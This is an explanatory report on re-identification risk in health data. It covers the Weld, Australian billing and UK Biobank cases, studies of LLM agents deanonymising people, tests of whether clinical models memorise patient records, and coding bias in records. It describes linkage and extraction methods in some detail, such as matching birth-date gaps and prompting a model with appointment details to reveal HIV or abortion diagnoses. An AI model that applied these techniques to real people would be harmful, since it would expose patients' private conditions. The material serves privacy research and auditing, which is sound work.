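Real ages are never spread that evenly. If nearly all the patients are between 60 and 80, there are only about 480 combinations, and a typical patient has 0.57 matches on average and about a 57% chance of having a unique record. The record of a 30-year-old who has the same operation is almost certainly unique. Surgeons also do most planned operations on weekdays, which puts more patients on each of those days. But if the colleague also knows which of a hundred similar hospitals treated the patient, the expected number of matches falls below 0.01 even in the older group.

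The best-known tests on health records differ a good deal in what the searcher had to know:

| Test | Data | What the searcher knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governor Weld, 1997 | Insurance claims on 135,000 patients | Date of birth, sex and postcode, from a voter list | One match, probably right |
| Australian claims, 2016–2017 | Bills for a tenth of the population over decades | Published facts about well-known people | 7 unique matches from 43 searches, 3 or 4 probably right |
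| New York hospital notes, 2026 | Notes on 170,283 patients, with identifiers removed | A full patient list, and similar notes to train a model on | At best 0.34% of patients identified |
| UK Biobank, 2026 | Hospital diagnoses and dates for over 400,000 volunteers | One volunteer's month and year of birth, and details of major surgery | Her hospital diagnoses |

### Governor Weld and the voter list

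When William Weld was governor of Massachusetts, the state's Group Insurance Commission gave out claims data that omitted names but included date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode. The computer scientist Latanya Sweeney bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20 (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011, *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data*). Six people on the list had Weld's birth date, and of the three men among them, only Weld lived in his postcode (Sweeney, 2002, *k-anonymity*).

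Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, multiplies two sexes, five postcodes and 365 birthdays in each of 100 years to get 365,000 possible combinations. There were only 54,805 voters, so most were probably the only one with their combination.

The identification influenced the American de-identification rules, and its reputation grew with them. Barth-Jones (2012) challenged it in *The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information*. The main objection is to "the myth of the perfect population register", a phrase quoted by IAPP (2012), a privacy professionals' association. A voter list leaves out residents who never registered. Sweeney had shown that Weld was the only *voter* who matched the medical record, but an unregistered man with the same date of birth could have lived in the same postcode.

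Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, estimated a 58% chance that Weld was truly unique and a 77% chance that Sweeney had the right record. Barth-Jones was therefore right that people retold the story with too much certainty, but if the claims had also given Weld's number of children (five), the chance of a correct match would have been 99.8%.

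The other dispute is over how many people the same three facts would expose. Sweeney estimated 87% of Americans, and notes in *Policy and Law* that a later team found 64% using newer population data and a different model. Barth-Jones (2016), in *Improving HIPAA De-identification Public Policy*, cites a 28% figure from 2013 and stresses that all these estimates apply to data as released before HIPAA.

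HIPAA's Safe Harbor method removes the exact birth dates and five-digit postcodes used in the Weld search. But in Health Data Management's *Data Re-Identification Remains Risk Despite HIPAA Safeguards*, Sweeney says that any unique combination of facts, demographic or not, can link a named dataset to an unnamed one if it appears in both. A national medical timeline contains many such combinations.

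### Australia's billing records

On 1 August 2016, Australia's Department of Health published the medical billing records of a tenth of the population on a public website. The files listed almost every Medicare service these people had used from 1984 to 2014 and almost every subsidised prescription from 2003 to 2014. The department hoped the data would help medical research, and people downloaded it about 1,500 times in a month. These details come from *Publication of MBS/PBS data* (2018), an investigation report by the privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner.

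To protect privacy, the department had encrypted patients' and doctors' numbers, given only a year of birth and one of four regions, deleted rare items, removed people over 100, and moved each patient's dates by up to 14 days. But it moved all of one patient's dates by the same amount, so the gaps between events stayed exact.

Three researchers at the University of Melbourne reversed the encryption of the doctors' numbers in September, and the department took the data down the same day it heard. *Health Data in an Open World* (Culnane, Rubinstein and Teague, 2017) describes how they then looked for patients without breaking any encryption. Teague began by searching for herself. The file had 17,310 women born in her year. Of these, 59 had children born in the same years as two of hers, and 23 of those lived in her home state. None matched the children's exact birthdays, so she wasn't in the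 sample. If she had been, facts that might appear on a Wikipedia page would have singled out her record.

More than 55,000 women in the file had a unique combination of birth year and dates on which they gave birth. Moving the dates further would still have left 30,000 women unique with shifts of up to 28 days, and more than 9,000 with shifts of up to 90 days. Shifts of 90 days would also ruin many studies of pregnancy.

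The team next tried to identify well-known people, using news stories about births, sports injuries and operations. They got seven unique matches from 43 searches and think three or four are right. A search that matches a single record in a 10% sample may have found a stranger who happens to fit. One man in the file seemed to match a senator who had once had tuberculosis, but national statistics showed four such men in his state at about that time, and the match was false.

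Culnane and colleagues estimate that the same searches on the whole population would have produced 30 or 40 very confident identifications. Sampling protected most Australians by leaving them out of the data. England's hospital data and Denmark's registers lack this protection because they cover nearly everybody, and developers of patient-timeline models usually want that coverage.

Some companies could have re-identified patients on a large scale. Of the 2.1 million patients with bills in 2014, nearly 900,000 had a yearly total of Medicare payments that no one else in the file shared. A health insurer that knew its customers' totals could have added up the payments in each record to find theirs, then read decades of their history from before they joined. Culnane and colleagues think such a breach might never be discovered.

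The government's response was mostly defensive. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019), by the same team, recounts it. The health minister accepted that doctors could be identified, but reportedly said that "No patient information has been compromised". The attorney-general tried unsuccessfully to make it a crime to re-identify people in published government data. The proposed offence would have applied retroactively, with no general exemption for research. It would have threatened the people who reported the problem more than an insurer re-identifying patients in private.

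The regulator found in 2018 that the department had broken privacy law by exposing doctors and by preparing the release carelessly, and it accepted the department's binding undertaking to improve. But it held that the patients were not "reasonably identifiable", because finding one took too much effort, the risk to any given patient was extremely low, and the 10% sample made a match hard to confirm. It still thought the researchers had probably identified a few people correctly.

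That reasoning works for an average patient but poorly for the unusual patients most at risk, who had rare procedures, gave birth very young or very late, or had their health reported in newspapers. Rocher and colleagues read European law as requiring protection for every person in a dataset before it counts as anonymous. Under that reading, the same findings would have led to the opposite result.

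### Does an incomplete dataset protect people?

A common defence, which the Australian regulator also made, is that when a file covers only some patients, any match could be wrong and the patient can plausibly deny it. Rocher and colleagues set out to measure how often such a match is right.

They built a statistical model that learns from a sample how common each characteristic is and which ones occur together. For any combination of characteristics, the model estimates *p*, the chance that a random person has it. Someone with that combination is unique in a population of *n* people with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−1</sup>. This is the formula used for Mrs Hall, but without assuming that patients are spread evenly across the combinations.

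The team tested the model on 210 populations drawn from censuses and surveys, where they could check whether a person really was unique. Even when the model had data on only 1% of a population, its predictions that someone was more than 95% likely to be unique were wrong about 5% of the time on American data and 7% on average. An attacker could therefore know which matches to trust, which removes most of the protection that deniability offers.

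The paper is best known for estimating that 15 demographic attributes would correctly re-identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset. The researchers used Massachusetts census data to estimate how many people have a unique combination of attributes, and didn't track those people down. An attacker would also need to know all 15 facts accurately, and real records contain errors. The risk also varies between people. A 33-year-old in Massachusetts is harder to single out than a 58-year-old, and people in a town of under 2,000 are easy to single out. For health data, the figure is best taken as a warning that extra columns quickly remove anonymity, not as the share of patients that someone will find.

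### The UK Biobank test

In March 2026 *The Guardian* tested whether a volunteer could be identified in a leaked file from UK Biobank, the research cohort whose records trained Delphi-2M. Researchers had accidentally posted parts of the data online with their computer code. The file held millions of dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 participants. The volunteer gave a reporter her month and year of birth and details of a major operation, and the reporter used these to find her hospital diagnoses, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online* (2026).

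UK Biobank is a charity that holds its volunteers' linked NHS records with their consent. The test therefore shows how well de-identification protects people in hospital data, but not whether a government may supply records without patients' consent.

Collins (2026), UK Biobank's chief executive, told participants that in 14 years the charity had found no evidence of anyone being "unwillingly identified". Collins argued that an attacker would need specific matching information from another source, and that the volunteer had chosen to provide hers.

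The need for matching information is a real limit, but all linkage requires it, and the information here was ordinary. A former partner, a cousin or an employer would often know somebody's birth month and the date of a major operation. The volunteer's agreement made the test ethical, but the search would be no harder without it for someone who already knew those facts. In an April *BMJ* editorial, *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously*, Rocher and Morley added that the ICO's guidance counts data as personal if someone could re-identify the people in it with public resources and ordinary investigative techniques.

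The reporter had the advantage of knowing that the volunteer had joined UK Biobank. The biobank covers less than 1% of the population, so a search for a random acquaintance would nearly always find nothing. A search is much more likely to succeed if the searcher knows that the person takes part, and participants have no particular reason to keep that secret.

### Chosen targets and undocumented attacks

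People who defend de-identification say that researchers choose their targets and usually choose data with weak protection, and the evidence supports both claims. El Emam and colleagues reviewed the fourteen published attacks they could find, up to October 2010, in which somebody actually identified people. On average the attackers identified about a quarter of the records, but most of the studies were small, and the plausible range for that average was 5% to 48%.

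Only two of the fourteen attacks used data that met an existing standard for de-identification, and only one of those was on health data. Its success rate was 0.013%, or roughly one record in 7,700. This is the best evidence that careful de-identification works, but it comes from a single study done before cheap language models existed. *Correction* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2015) disclosed that El Emam had founded a de-identification company and that the other authors had done paid consulting on the subject. These interests don't make the count wrong, and the authors themselves said the evidence was too thin to settle whether de-identification works.

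The published record is biased in both directions. Researchers and editors are less interested in failed attacks, which makes de-identification look weaker than it is. But people who re-identify patients for harmful purposes have reason to hide it, so some successful attacks go unreported and de-identification looks stronger. For example, El Emam and colleagues mention an anecdote about a banker who matched loan applicants against a cancer registry, which the banker would be unlikely to publish.

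The lack of documented attacks is therefore stronger evidence against mass re-identification than against searches for one person. If criminals were identifying patients by the million and selling the results, some of it would probably have surfaced. But a jealous ex-husband, whom a patient may well fear more, can look up one record without leaving a trace, and nobody counts such searches.

Secure data environments help with both threats. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review, found no published re-identification method for settings that admit only legitimate users and stop them from bringing in other data. But Mrs Hall's colleague could identify her without other data, using an approved login and a memory of when she was off work. The environment has to rely on vetting, logs and penalties to guard against this.

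### What AI changes

Looking up a record in a file of hospital dates takes one database query. The slow parts of linking a record to a person have always been collecting facts about that person and deciding whether an imperfect match is good enough, and AI agents now do both.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), Lermen, Paleka and colleagues took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their real profiles, removed the direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to identify each one. It named 226 of them correctly (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were right. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4 and took minutes, where a human investigator might need hours. People who link their real profiles are easier to find than people who try to hide, so the 67% is probably too high for the average user. The researchers think the agents use the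 same clues as a skilled investigator, but at a much lower cost.

Agents also replace some of the expertise needed to re-identify people. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) repeated a famous attack on film ratings that Netflix had released. The agent got a few ratings with some errors added and had to find the right person among 1,000. With two ratings, GPT-5 succeeded 79.2% of the time and Claude 4.5 succeeded 53.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% for an algorithm that specialists had designed for the task. With eight ratings, all three were right at least 97% of the time, so the agents' main advantage is that nobody had to write the algorithm. In a second test, a web-connected agent identified ten people from 40 old search histories. The researchers had picked those histories because they kept mentioning the same places, jobs or interests, so the 25%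 rate can't be used as an estimate for ordinary users.

Neither study used health records, but Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used clinicians' notes from a New York hospital system in *Paradox of De-identification*. They removed the identifiers with standard software, then trained a small language model to guess the year and month of each note and the patient's sex, borough, neighbourhood income and type of insurance. The model got sex right more than 99.7% of the time. They then used its guesses to narrow down a list of patients and picked one at random from those left. The best version found the right patient 0.34% of the time, about 37 times as often as guessing the most common values.

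That is about one patient in 300, and the attacker in this test had a complete patient list and plenty of similar notes to learn from. But picking at random is a crude final step, and an agent that could search the web might do much better. The team also applies its rate to the 278 million Americans who live in cities and estimates that over 800,000 of them would be exposed. This estimate is hard to accept, because the rate should fall as the list of candidates grows and more people fit each guess.

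Most national programmes supply coded medical histories, and none of the three studies measured how cheaply an agent can link public facts to them. The film ratings are the closest comparison, since they are also lists of dated events under a code. The Australian team prepared its 43 searches by reading news stories one at a time. If the comparison holds, an agent could now do the same work for perhaps a hundred dollars and extend it to thousands of people. The department can't recall the copies that people downloaded in 2016, so anyone who kept one could run those searches today.

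## Experiments on whether models retain patient records

Someone who wants to re-identify Mrs Hall by linkage needs a file of records to search. A developer who leaves a secure data environment with only a model's weights has no such file, unless people can retrieve records from the weights. If they can, the limits on those records should also apply to the model, and European regulators would treat it as personal data. Otherwise, there is much less reason to stop a hospital abroad from using the model. Researchers have tested whether retrieval is possible on several kinds of model, and the results depend heavily on whether the model was trained on coded events or doctors' notes.

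### Telling memory from good prediction

Suppose a tester gives a model the first half of Mrs Hall's record, and the model correctly predicts that she will soon take metformin, the usual first drug for type 2 diabetes. This does not show whether the model memorised her record, because most people with her diagnosis take metformin and a good model would predict the same for a patient outside its training data. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. A model should suggest tuberculosis for a 36-year-old with weight loss and a cough, but not for one with high blood pressure and a sore knee just because that patient had tuberculosis in the training data.

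Testers therefore keep some patients out of the training data and run the same test on both groups. The score for held-out patients shows how much the model can work out from general medical patterns. Only the extra accuracy on training patients counts as memorisation.

Four tests are common:

- For reconstruction, the tester supplies part of a patient's history, has the model continue it, and counts how many of the generated events match the real ones.
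- To test disclosure of a sensitive diagnosis, the tester leaves the diagnosis out of the prompt and checks how often the model produces it anyway.
- Membership inference starts from a whole record. Models tend to assign slightly higher probabilities to sequences they trained on, so the tester looks for unusually confident predictions.
- Canaries are random labels that the developer plants in the training data. Nothing in a patient's medical history predicts the label, so a model that recovers it more often than chance must have memorised it.

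Testers usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the feature in question, such as an HIV diagnosis or canary label A, than to one who doesn't. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect model reaches 1.0. An AUROC of 0.549 means the model picks the right patient in about 55 pairs out of 100, which is better than chance but would be of little use for blackmail.

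### Coded timelines

The most careful test of a patient-timeline model is *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models*, a November 2026 workshop paper by Stibbe and three colleagues. They trained a small model with 49.5 million weights on 228,508 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public research dataset from one Boston hospital. They saved copies of it early in training, at the point when it predicted held-out patients best, and when their four days of computing ran out.

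The reconstruction test used 3,000 training patients and 3,000 held-out patients with long records. The model saw up to 400 tokens of each history and had to produce the next 100. Longer histories improved the predictions for both groups. Predictions were more accurate for training patients only in the two later copies, with 320 to 400 tokens of history. The difference was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, or less than one extra correct token per patient.

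The disclosure test used 300 training and 300 held-out patients diagnosed with depression. Each prompt was the shortest opening of the patient's record that matched no other patient in the training data, and the model generated 20 continuations of it.

| Copy of the model | Continuations with depression, training patients | Same, held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 15.5% | 14.9% |
| Best | 16.4% | 16.8% |
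| Final | 16.0% | 17.4% |

All three differences are small enough to be chance. However, the model generated at most 1,000 tokens from a short opening, and for about a third of the training patients with depression, the diagnosis first appears after the 1,000th token. For those patients, the model may have stopped before it reached the diagnosis.

For the canary test, the team trained a second model on the same records, with a random label, A or B, at the end of each. The AUROC for recovering the label was 0.512 in the early copy and 0.549 in the best one, and it stayed at about 0.5, which is chance, for held-out patients. So the model retained some medically meaningless information about individuals, but very little about each one. The best copy gave the correct label a probability above 55% for 30,529 training patients, and the wrong label a probability that high for 22,311. It gave the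 correct label a probability above 75% for only one patient, and the wrong label a probability that high for one other.

A weak result could also mean that the test is bad at finding memorisation. To check, the team overtrained a model on only 1,000 patients. Its AUROC was 1.000 and it strongly favoured the correct label for 979 of them, but it did no better than chance on people it hadn't seen. The test can therefore detect strong memorisation.

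The main problem with these results is that they are averages. A reconstruction gap of 0.65 points could mean that the model has memorised a tiny amount about every patient, or that it reproduces the whole passage for about 20 of the 3,000 patients and nothing about the rest. The depression test is even less sensitive, because one fully memorised patient among 300 would move the rate by about a third of a point, and the margin of error was about two points. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) warns that average membership scores can hide leakage concentrated in individual records, and that better-designed canaries can expose leaks that weaker ones miss. The canary counts are some evidence against concentrated leakage here, since almost no patient stood out. But the canaries were simple binary labels, which may behave differently from a rare disease.

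Tonekaboni and colleagues had tested a different model, EHRMamba2, on data from the same hospital a year earlier. They gave it the patient's age, or the first 10, 20 or 50 codes in the record, and scored how well it predicted three groups of stigmatised conditions:

| Group of conditions | AUROC, age only | AUROC, first 50 codes |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious diseases | 0.548 | 0.742 |
| Substance abuse | 0.622 | 0.751 |
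| Mental health | 0.604 | 0.724 |

The increase alone doesn't show that the model memorized patient records, because 50 codes of anyone's medical history are informative and these scores don't separate training patients from held-out ones. The team's membership test compared the two groups, using up to 1,024 tokens per patient, and found no statistically significant difference.

They then looked at individual patients for whom the model produced a sensitive diagnosis in more than 30% of its continuations. One had a very low count of CD8 cells, a type of immune cell, and the model predicted HIV, a reasonable inference from that result. Another was a 48-year-old who came to the emergency department with a history of falls and soon went home. The model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations. The researchers count this as a failure because the prompt contained no relevant clue, but many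 doctors would ask such a patient about drinking.

For such cases the paper proposes a perturbation test, which changes a personal detail in the prompt, such as age, and keeps the rest the same. If the sensitive prediction disappears when the patient's age is raised by a year or two, the model probably relied on one person's record. In the paper's two examples, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the prediction held for people of similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. The test needs no held-out patients, so a hospital could run it on a model it had bought.

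The team also prompted the model with an age and a diagnosis that occurs only once in the training data. Two of these diagnoses, dependence on sedatives and a mild manic episode, led to worrying predictions. But both already belong to the categories being tested, so the model could have predicted the category without having memorized any patient's record.

### Doctors' notes

Models trained on free text have been tested for longer, and the first results were reassuring. In *Does BERT Pretrained on Clinical Notes Reveal Sensitive Data?*, Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2021) trained BERT, an early language model that fills in blanks, on hospital notes into which they had inserted invented names. They then had it complete sentences like "Mr Smith is a patient with ___". It matched patients to their conditions with an AUROC of 0.614, while ranking the conditions by how common they were, without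 using the name, scored 0.926. The researchers concluded that simple methods couldn't extract anything meaningful, but warned that better attacks might.

Later models are larger and write whole passages. For *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine* (published in *Nature Communications* in June 2026), Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) adapted Meta's Llama 3 to 10,000 inpatient records from Yale New Haven Health, deliberately leaving in patients' identifying details. They gave the model the opening of each record and compared its continuation with the real text. Across the 10,000 outputs, it reproduced 3,192 identifiers: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations. The researchers then read 200 of the outputs that overlapped most clearly with the originals and found 30 identifiers that their detection software had missed, along with 98 other sensitive details, including histories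 of substance use and facts about relatives.

The study used a weaker comparison than a held-out group of patients. Li and colleagues compared the adapted model with the same model before adaptation, which had seen none of the notes. The share of outputs that copied at least 30 tokens in a row rose from zero to 2.3% with a 50-token opening, and from 7.2% to 28.2% with a 500-token opening. Some of the increase could come from the hospital's standard phrases and the names of doctors who sign many reports, which a model also learns during adaptation. Testing the model on Yale patients outside the training data would have shown how much.

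Developers can't count on good training practice to prevent memorisation. The Yale model's copying had risen substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, but its diagnoses kept improving until the seventh. Stopping when accuracy peaked would therefore leave much of the memorised text in the model. Further training doesn't reliably remove it either. Another medical model in the study kept up to 87% of the passages it had memorised from public clinical guidelines after developers adapted it to a new task.

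Ronaghi, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2026), in *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs*, report the strongest evidence that a medical model can reveal private information about patients in its training data. They further trained Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with about 9 billion weights, on 378,035 identifiable notes about 26,948 patients of small American family practices. For each of six sensitive diagnoses, they assembled 400 patients, half of whom were in the training data, and matched the two groups on age, sex and number of notes. They then varied what an attacker knew.

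Given facts an acquaintance might know, such as age, marital status, job and number of children, the model revealed diagnoses no better than chance. The next prompts included the patient's name, date of birth, latest visit date, doctor and practice location, which a billing clerk or household member could easily see. The model then reproduced passages word for word in 95.9% of its outputs, drawing on an average of 2.8 of the patient's notes. Its AUROC was 0.91 for revealing an abortion and 0.82 for revealing HIV. A controlling partner who finds an appointment letter would have nearly all the information needed for this attack.

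Two details make these figures less alarming. The team included only patients with at least one sensitive diagnosis in training, to study the worst case. 36% of the copied text was template wording, such as a list of symptoms the patient doesn't have, which reveals little about anyone.

Doctors often copy an earlier note into a new one and change a few lines, so training data can contain nearly the same text many times, which makes it easier for a model to memorise. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, found that a near-duplicate can add up to 0.8 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, and that the usual software for removing duplicates leaves near-duplicates in place.

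Some models that learned from notes leak less. *Exploring Membership Inference Vulnerabilities in Clinical Large Language Models* (2025) tested a model that answers questions about patient records and found only a small difference between examples the model was trained on and examples it wasn't.

### When the patient comes back

Memorisation can also harm patients without any attacker. Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Memorisation bias in medical AI*, tested whether training a model on a patient's old records changes its later predictions about that patient. For each of four datasets, including heart traces and chest X-rays, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. About 100 models had therefore seen any given patient's earlier records, and about 100 hadn't. The team compared the two groups of models' predictions on the patient's later records, which no model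 had seen. This is stricter than comparing two sets of patients, because both groups of models are tested on the same patient.

In emergency-department records, how often the predictions changed depended on the type of model:

| Type of model | Later records with a changed prediction | Training records with a changed prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (many decision trees that vote) | 2.25% | 93.53% |
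| Neural network | 0.12% | 3.61% |
| Logistic regression | 0.04% | 0.77% |

When the researchers sorted the models into two groups at random, no record showed a significant change. Most effects were small, but across the four datasets a few predictions moved by more than 70 percentage points. In heart traces, some effects appeared more than 25 years after the patient's last training record.

When models had trained on a patient's old records, their predictions for that patient moved towards the earlier state of health. For example, if a patient's normal heart traces were in the training data and she later has a heart attack, the model may give the heart attack a lower probability than it would for an otherwise identical patient whose records it had not trained on. In simulated use, Knolle and colleagues found that models missed new conditions more often in people whose old records they had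 trained on. The models also did better than they should have on people whose health hadn't changed, so a hospital that tests a model on its own former patients may overestimate its accuracy.

This result is awkward for national programmes, which often use a model on the same population that supplied the records. The hospital could protect Mrs Hall by reading her trace without the model, but only if it knew that she was in the training data, which de-identification hides. However, the experiment used models that diagnose from a single record, and nobody has repeated it on a patient-timeline model.

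### What an attacker must already know

*Protecting Patient Privacy in Clinical Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Stempfle and colleagues, August 2026) proposed rating leaks on two axes. The first is what someone must know about a patient to trigger the leak, from nothing specific to information linked to that person, such as a medication list. The second is how directly the leaked details identify the patient, from details that someone could link to a person with outside help, such as a brain scan without a name, to details that identify the person directly.

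In one of the paper's scenarios, a hospital buys a model to help write discharge summaries. The vendor had adapted it on old summaries that still contained names. A doctor types "Follow up with cardiology, Dr." and accepts the suggested ending, which contains another patient's name and a telephone number. The doctor meant no harm and mentioned only a cardiology follow-up, which the paper counts as some information linked to a patient. The case is therefore towards the milder end of the first axis, but it is at the severe end of the second because the output identifies somebody. For such leaks, the framework calls for closer monitoring and a stronger effort to fix the model. It calls for wider testing and tighter access when a leak requires no information about a particular patient.

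The experiments can be compared in the same way:

| Study | Training data | What the tester supplied | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stibbe and colleagues | Coded records, 228,508 patients | Up to 400 tokens of history | Less than one extra correct token in 100 |
| Tonekaboni and colleagues, 2025 | Coded records, same hospital | Up to 1,024 tokens of history | No reliable sign of membership |
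| Lehman and colleagues | Notes with invented names, 27,906 patients | A name | Conditions, less accurately than a ranking by frequency |
| Li and colleagues | Notes with identifiers, 10,000 patients | The opening of the record | 3,192 identifiers |
| Ronaghi and colleagues | Notes with identifiers, 26,948 patients | Appointment details | Abortion (0.91) and HIV (0.82) |

Marzyeh Ghassemi, who worked on both Tonekaboni papers, makes the practical argument for this approach in MIT News' *MIT scientists investigate memorization risk in the age of clinical AI*. An attacker who must already know the dates and values of a dozen laboratory tests has little reason to attack a model, because they evidently have the record. This argument is persuasive for most patients, but less so for someone with one secret, such as an abortion, whose former partner knows the rest of her medical history well.

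The framework is coarse because it can count both a public social media post and a private list of all someone's medications as information linked to a person. The tiers that Ronaghi and colleagues used are more informative because their result depended on the difference between casual knowledge and an appointment reminder.

### Why the results differ, and a national model

The studies of coded records and the studies of notes disagree less than their headline findings suggest, because they tested different things. The family-practice notes kept patients' names and dates of birth, which an attacker can use to retrieve a particular patient's record. Coded timelines contain neither, so an attacker has to supply part of a patient's medical history instead, and the model can infer much from that history without having memorized the patient's record.

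The models also differ in their capacity to store patient records. A crude measure is the number of weights per training patient. The Boston timeline model has about 217. The deliberately overtrained version has about 50,000, if the team kept the network the same size. The family-practice model has over 300,000, though it needs most of them for general language. Delphi-2M, which was trained in Britain and tested in Denmark, has about five and could not store most people's histories in detail. Similarly, *Unconditional latent diffusion models memorize patient imaging data* (2025) reports that models that generate medical images memorise less when they are smaller or trained on more data, and more when they are overtrained.

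By this measure a national model should memorise less about a typical person than the Boston model did, unless it is very large. The Foresight project used the Llama 2 family of models, whose smallest version has 7 billion weights, or about 120 for each of the 57 million people in England's data. Membership in the national data also reveals little. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* (2026) points out that if the training data cover a whole population, everybody already knows who is in them. However, strong evidence that an English patient was *not* in the data might show that she had opted out. Membership would also matter if a developer adapted the national model using data from a smaller group, such as patients at an addiction clinic.

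These findings offer little reassurance to people with rare diseases. A model has few similar patients to learn from, so it may do best by memorising the ones it has. Knolle and colleagues cite earlier theoretical and experimental work that found such memorisation necessary for the best accuracy when a dataset contains many unusual cases. A national file contains nearly all of a country's rare patients, and anyone who knows one of them can easily think of a prompt to try. However, the Boston model that Tonekaboni and colleagues tested produced rare codes less often than they occur in the data, so simple prompts may seldom elicit them. An average over thousands of patients can't show how exposed these patients are, so testers would have to plant canaries in the records of unusual patients and report the worst cases.

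The evidence on coded timelines also comes from one American hospital, and from models far smaller than a national programme could afford. The Boston data cover hospital care, while England's link GP visits, prescriptions and deaths, which makes each history more distinctive. Most of the tests used only prompts, whereas a company that holds the weights can examine the model's internals and adapt it to extract more. One test's failure to extract records also doesn't mean later tests will fail. Tests of BERT in 2021 found almost nothing using a patient's name, but five years later a different model revealed HIV diagnoses to someone with an appointment letter.

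For now, the case for letting weights leave a secure environment is much stronger for a model trained on coded events than for one trained on notes. This matters for Foresight because Dobson, who co-leads the research, would like to add clinicians' notes to its data. If NHS England based its approval on tests of the coded version, it would learn little from them about a version that also used notes.

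## Studies of coding, missing patients and institutional priorities in the data

A model can be wrong about whole groups of patients even if it has memorised no individual's records, because it learns from what institutions wrote down. A diabetes code in a national file means that a patient reached a doctor, the doctor ordered a test and somebody entered the result. Some ill people are missed at each step, more often in some groups than in others.

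### A worked example

In an invented example, two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 (20%) with diabetes. Doctors have diagnosed and coded 90% of the cases in the first group but only 60% in the second, where people find it harder to get an appointment. The file therefore shows 180 people with diabetes in the first group (18%) and 120 in the second (12%).

A model that fits this file perfectly predicts a risk one third lower for the second group, although the real risks are equal. Tests on held-out patients from the same file won't reveal the error, because those patients' records have the same gap and the predictions will match them.

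The error can also grow. Suppose the health service offers check-ups to the people with the highest predicted risk. Fewer people in the second group get one, so doctors find fewer of its 80 undiagnosed cases, and the next version of the model is trained on even more skewed data.

### Predicting cost instead of illness

The best-known case involves a commercial tool that American health systems used to pick patients for extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) compared the tool's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital with their medical records. The hospital automatically put forward anyone who scored above the 97th percentile for this help. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions,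 compared with 3.8 for White patients.

The tool did not use race. It predicted each patient's medical costs for the following year about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, for example, Black patients cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so the tool's scores understated how ill they were relative to White patients. The researchers point to barriers to care such as transport and work, and to distrust and discrimination in the clinic. If the tool had treated equally ill patients alike, the Black share of those automatically selected would have risen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

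The team then trained three new models on the same patients with the same method, changing only the outcome each model predicted. The results below are for the patients each model ranked in the top 3%.

| Outcome the model predicted | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
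| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

A ministry that wants to save money would choose the first row, and one that wants to reach the sickest people would choose the last. Either could defend its choice without mentioning race. Similar choices arise in national programmes. Foresight's public record, for example, includes a proposal to identify people at risk of emergency admission, an outcome that depends on how ill people are and how easily they can see a GP.

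Doctors did little to correct the tool. They reviewed every patient scored above the 55th percentile and could choose whom to enrol, but 19.2% of the patients who joined were Black, compared with 18.3% if patients had been selected at random within each score band.

The researchers counted chronic conditions from recorded diagnoses, which may also be less complete for Black patients. If so, the true gap is wider than they found. They also checked blood pressure, blood sugar and kidney tests, which showed that Black patients were sicker at the same score, but patients have these results only if somebody ordered the tests.

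### What the timing of a test reveals

Even a laboratory result comes with information about the hospital as well as the patient. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients seen at two Boston hospitals in a single year. For 272 kinds of test, they compared how well the result and the timing of the order each predicted whether the patient would be alive three years later.

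Whether a test had been ordered was significantly associated with survival for 233 of the 272 tests, after adjusting for age, sex and race. For 174 tests, timing or results improved on predictions from those three characteristics, and timing was the better predictor for 118 of them (68%). Timing is informative because doctors seldom order blood tests at 4 am unless they are worried about a patient. Patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am had a survival rate of 85.4%, lower than patients tested at 4 pm whose counts were abnormally low (93.0%) or high (91.4%).

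This matters for patient-timeline models, which take in the gaps between events as tokens. In the Boston data, the number of hours between two tests was the best single predictor for 76 of 210 kinds of test, while the result itself was best for 56. A timeline model can therefore score well by learning when doctors are worried enough to order tests. That is useful at the hospital where it trained, but at a hospital that draws every patient's blood before the morning ward round, the model would greatly overestimate how many patients are dying.

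Agniel and colleagues used simple models with one kind of test at a time, so a model with the full history would probably depend less on timing. They also object to calling these effects noise, because the timing carries real information that analysts can model openly. Removing that information is also hard. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* reports that the pattern of testing was still partly accessible to the prediction model even after a separately trained model filled in the blood results that doctors had not ordered.

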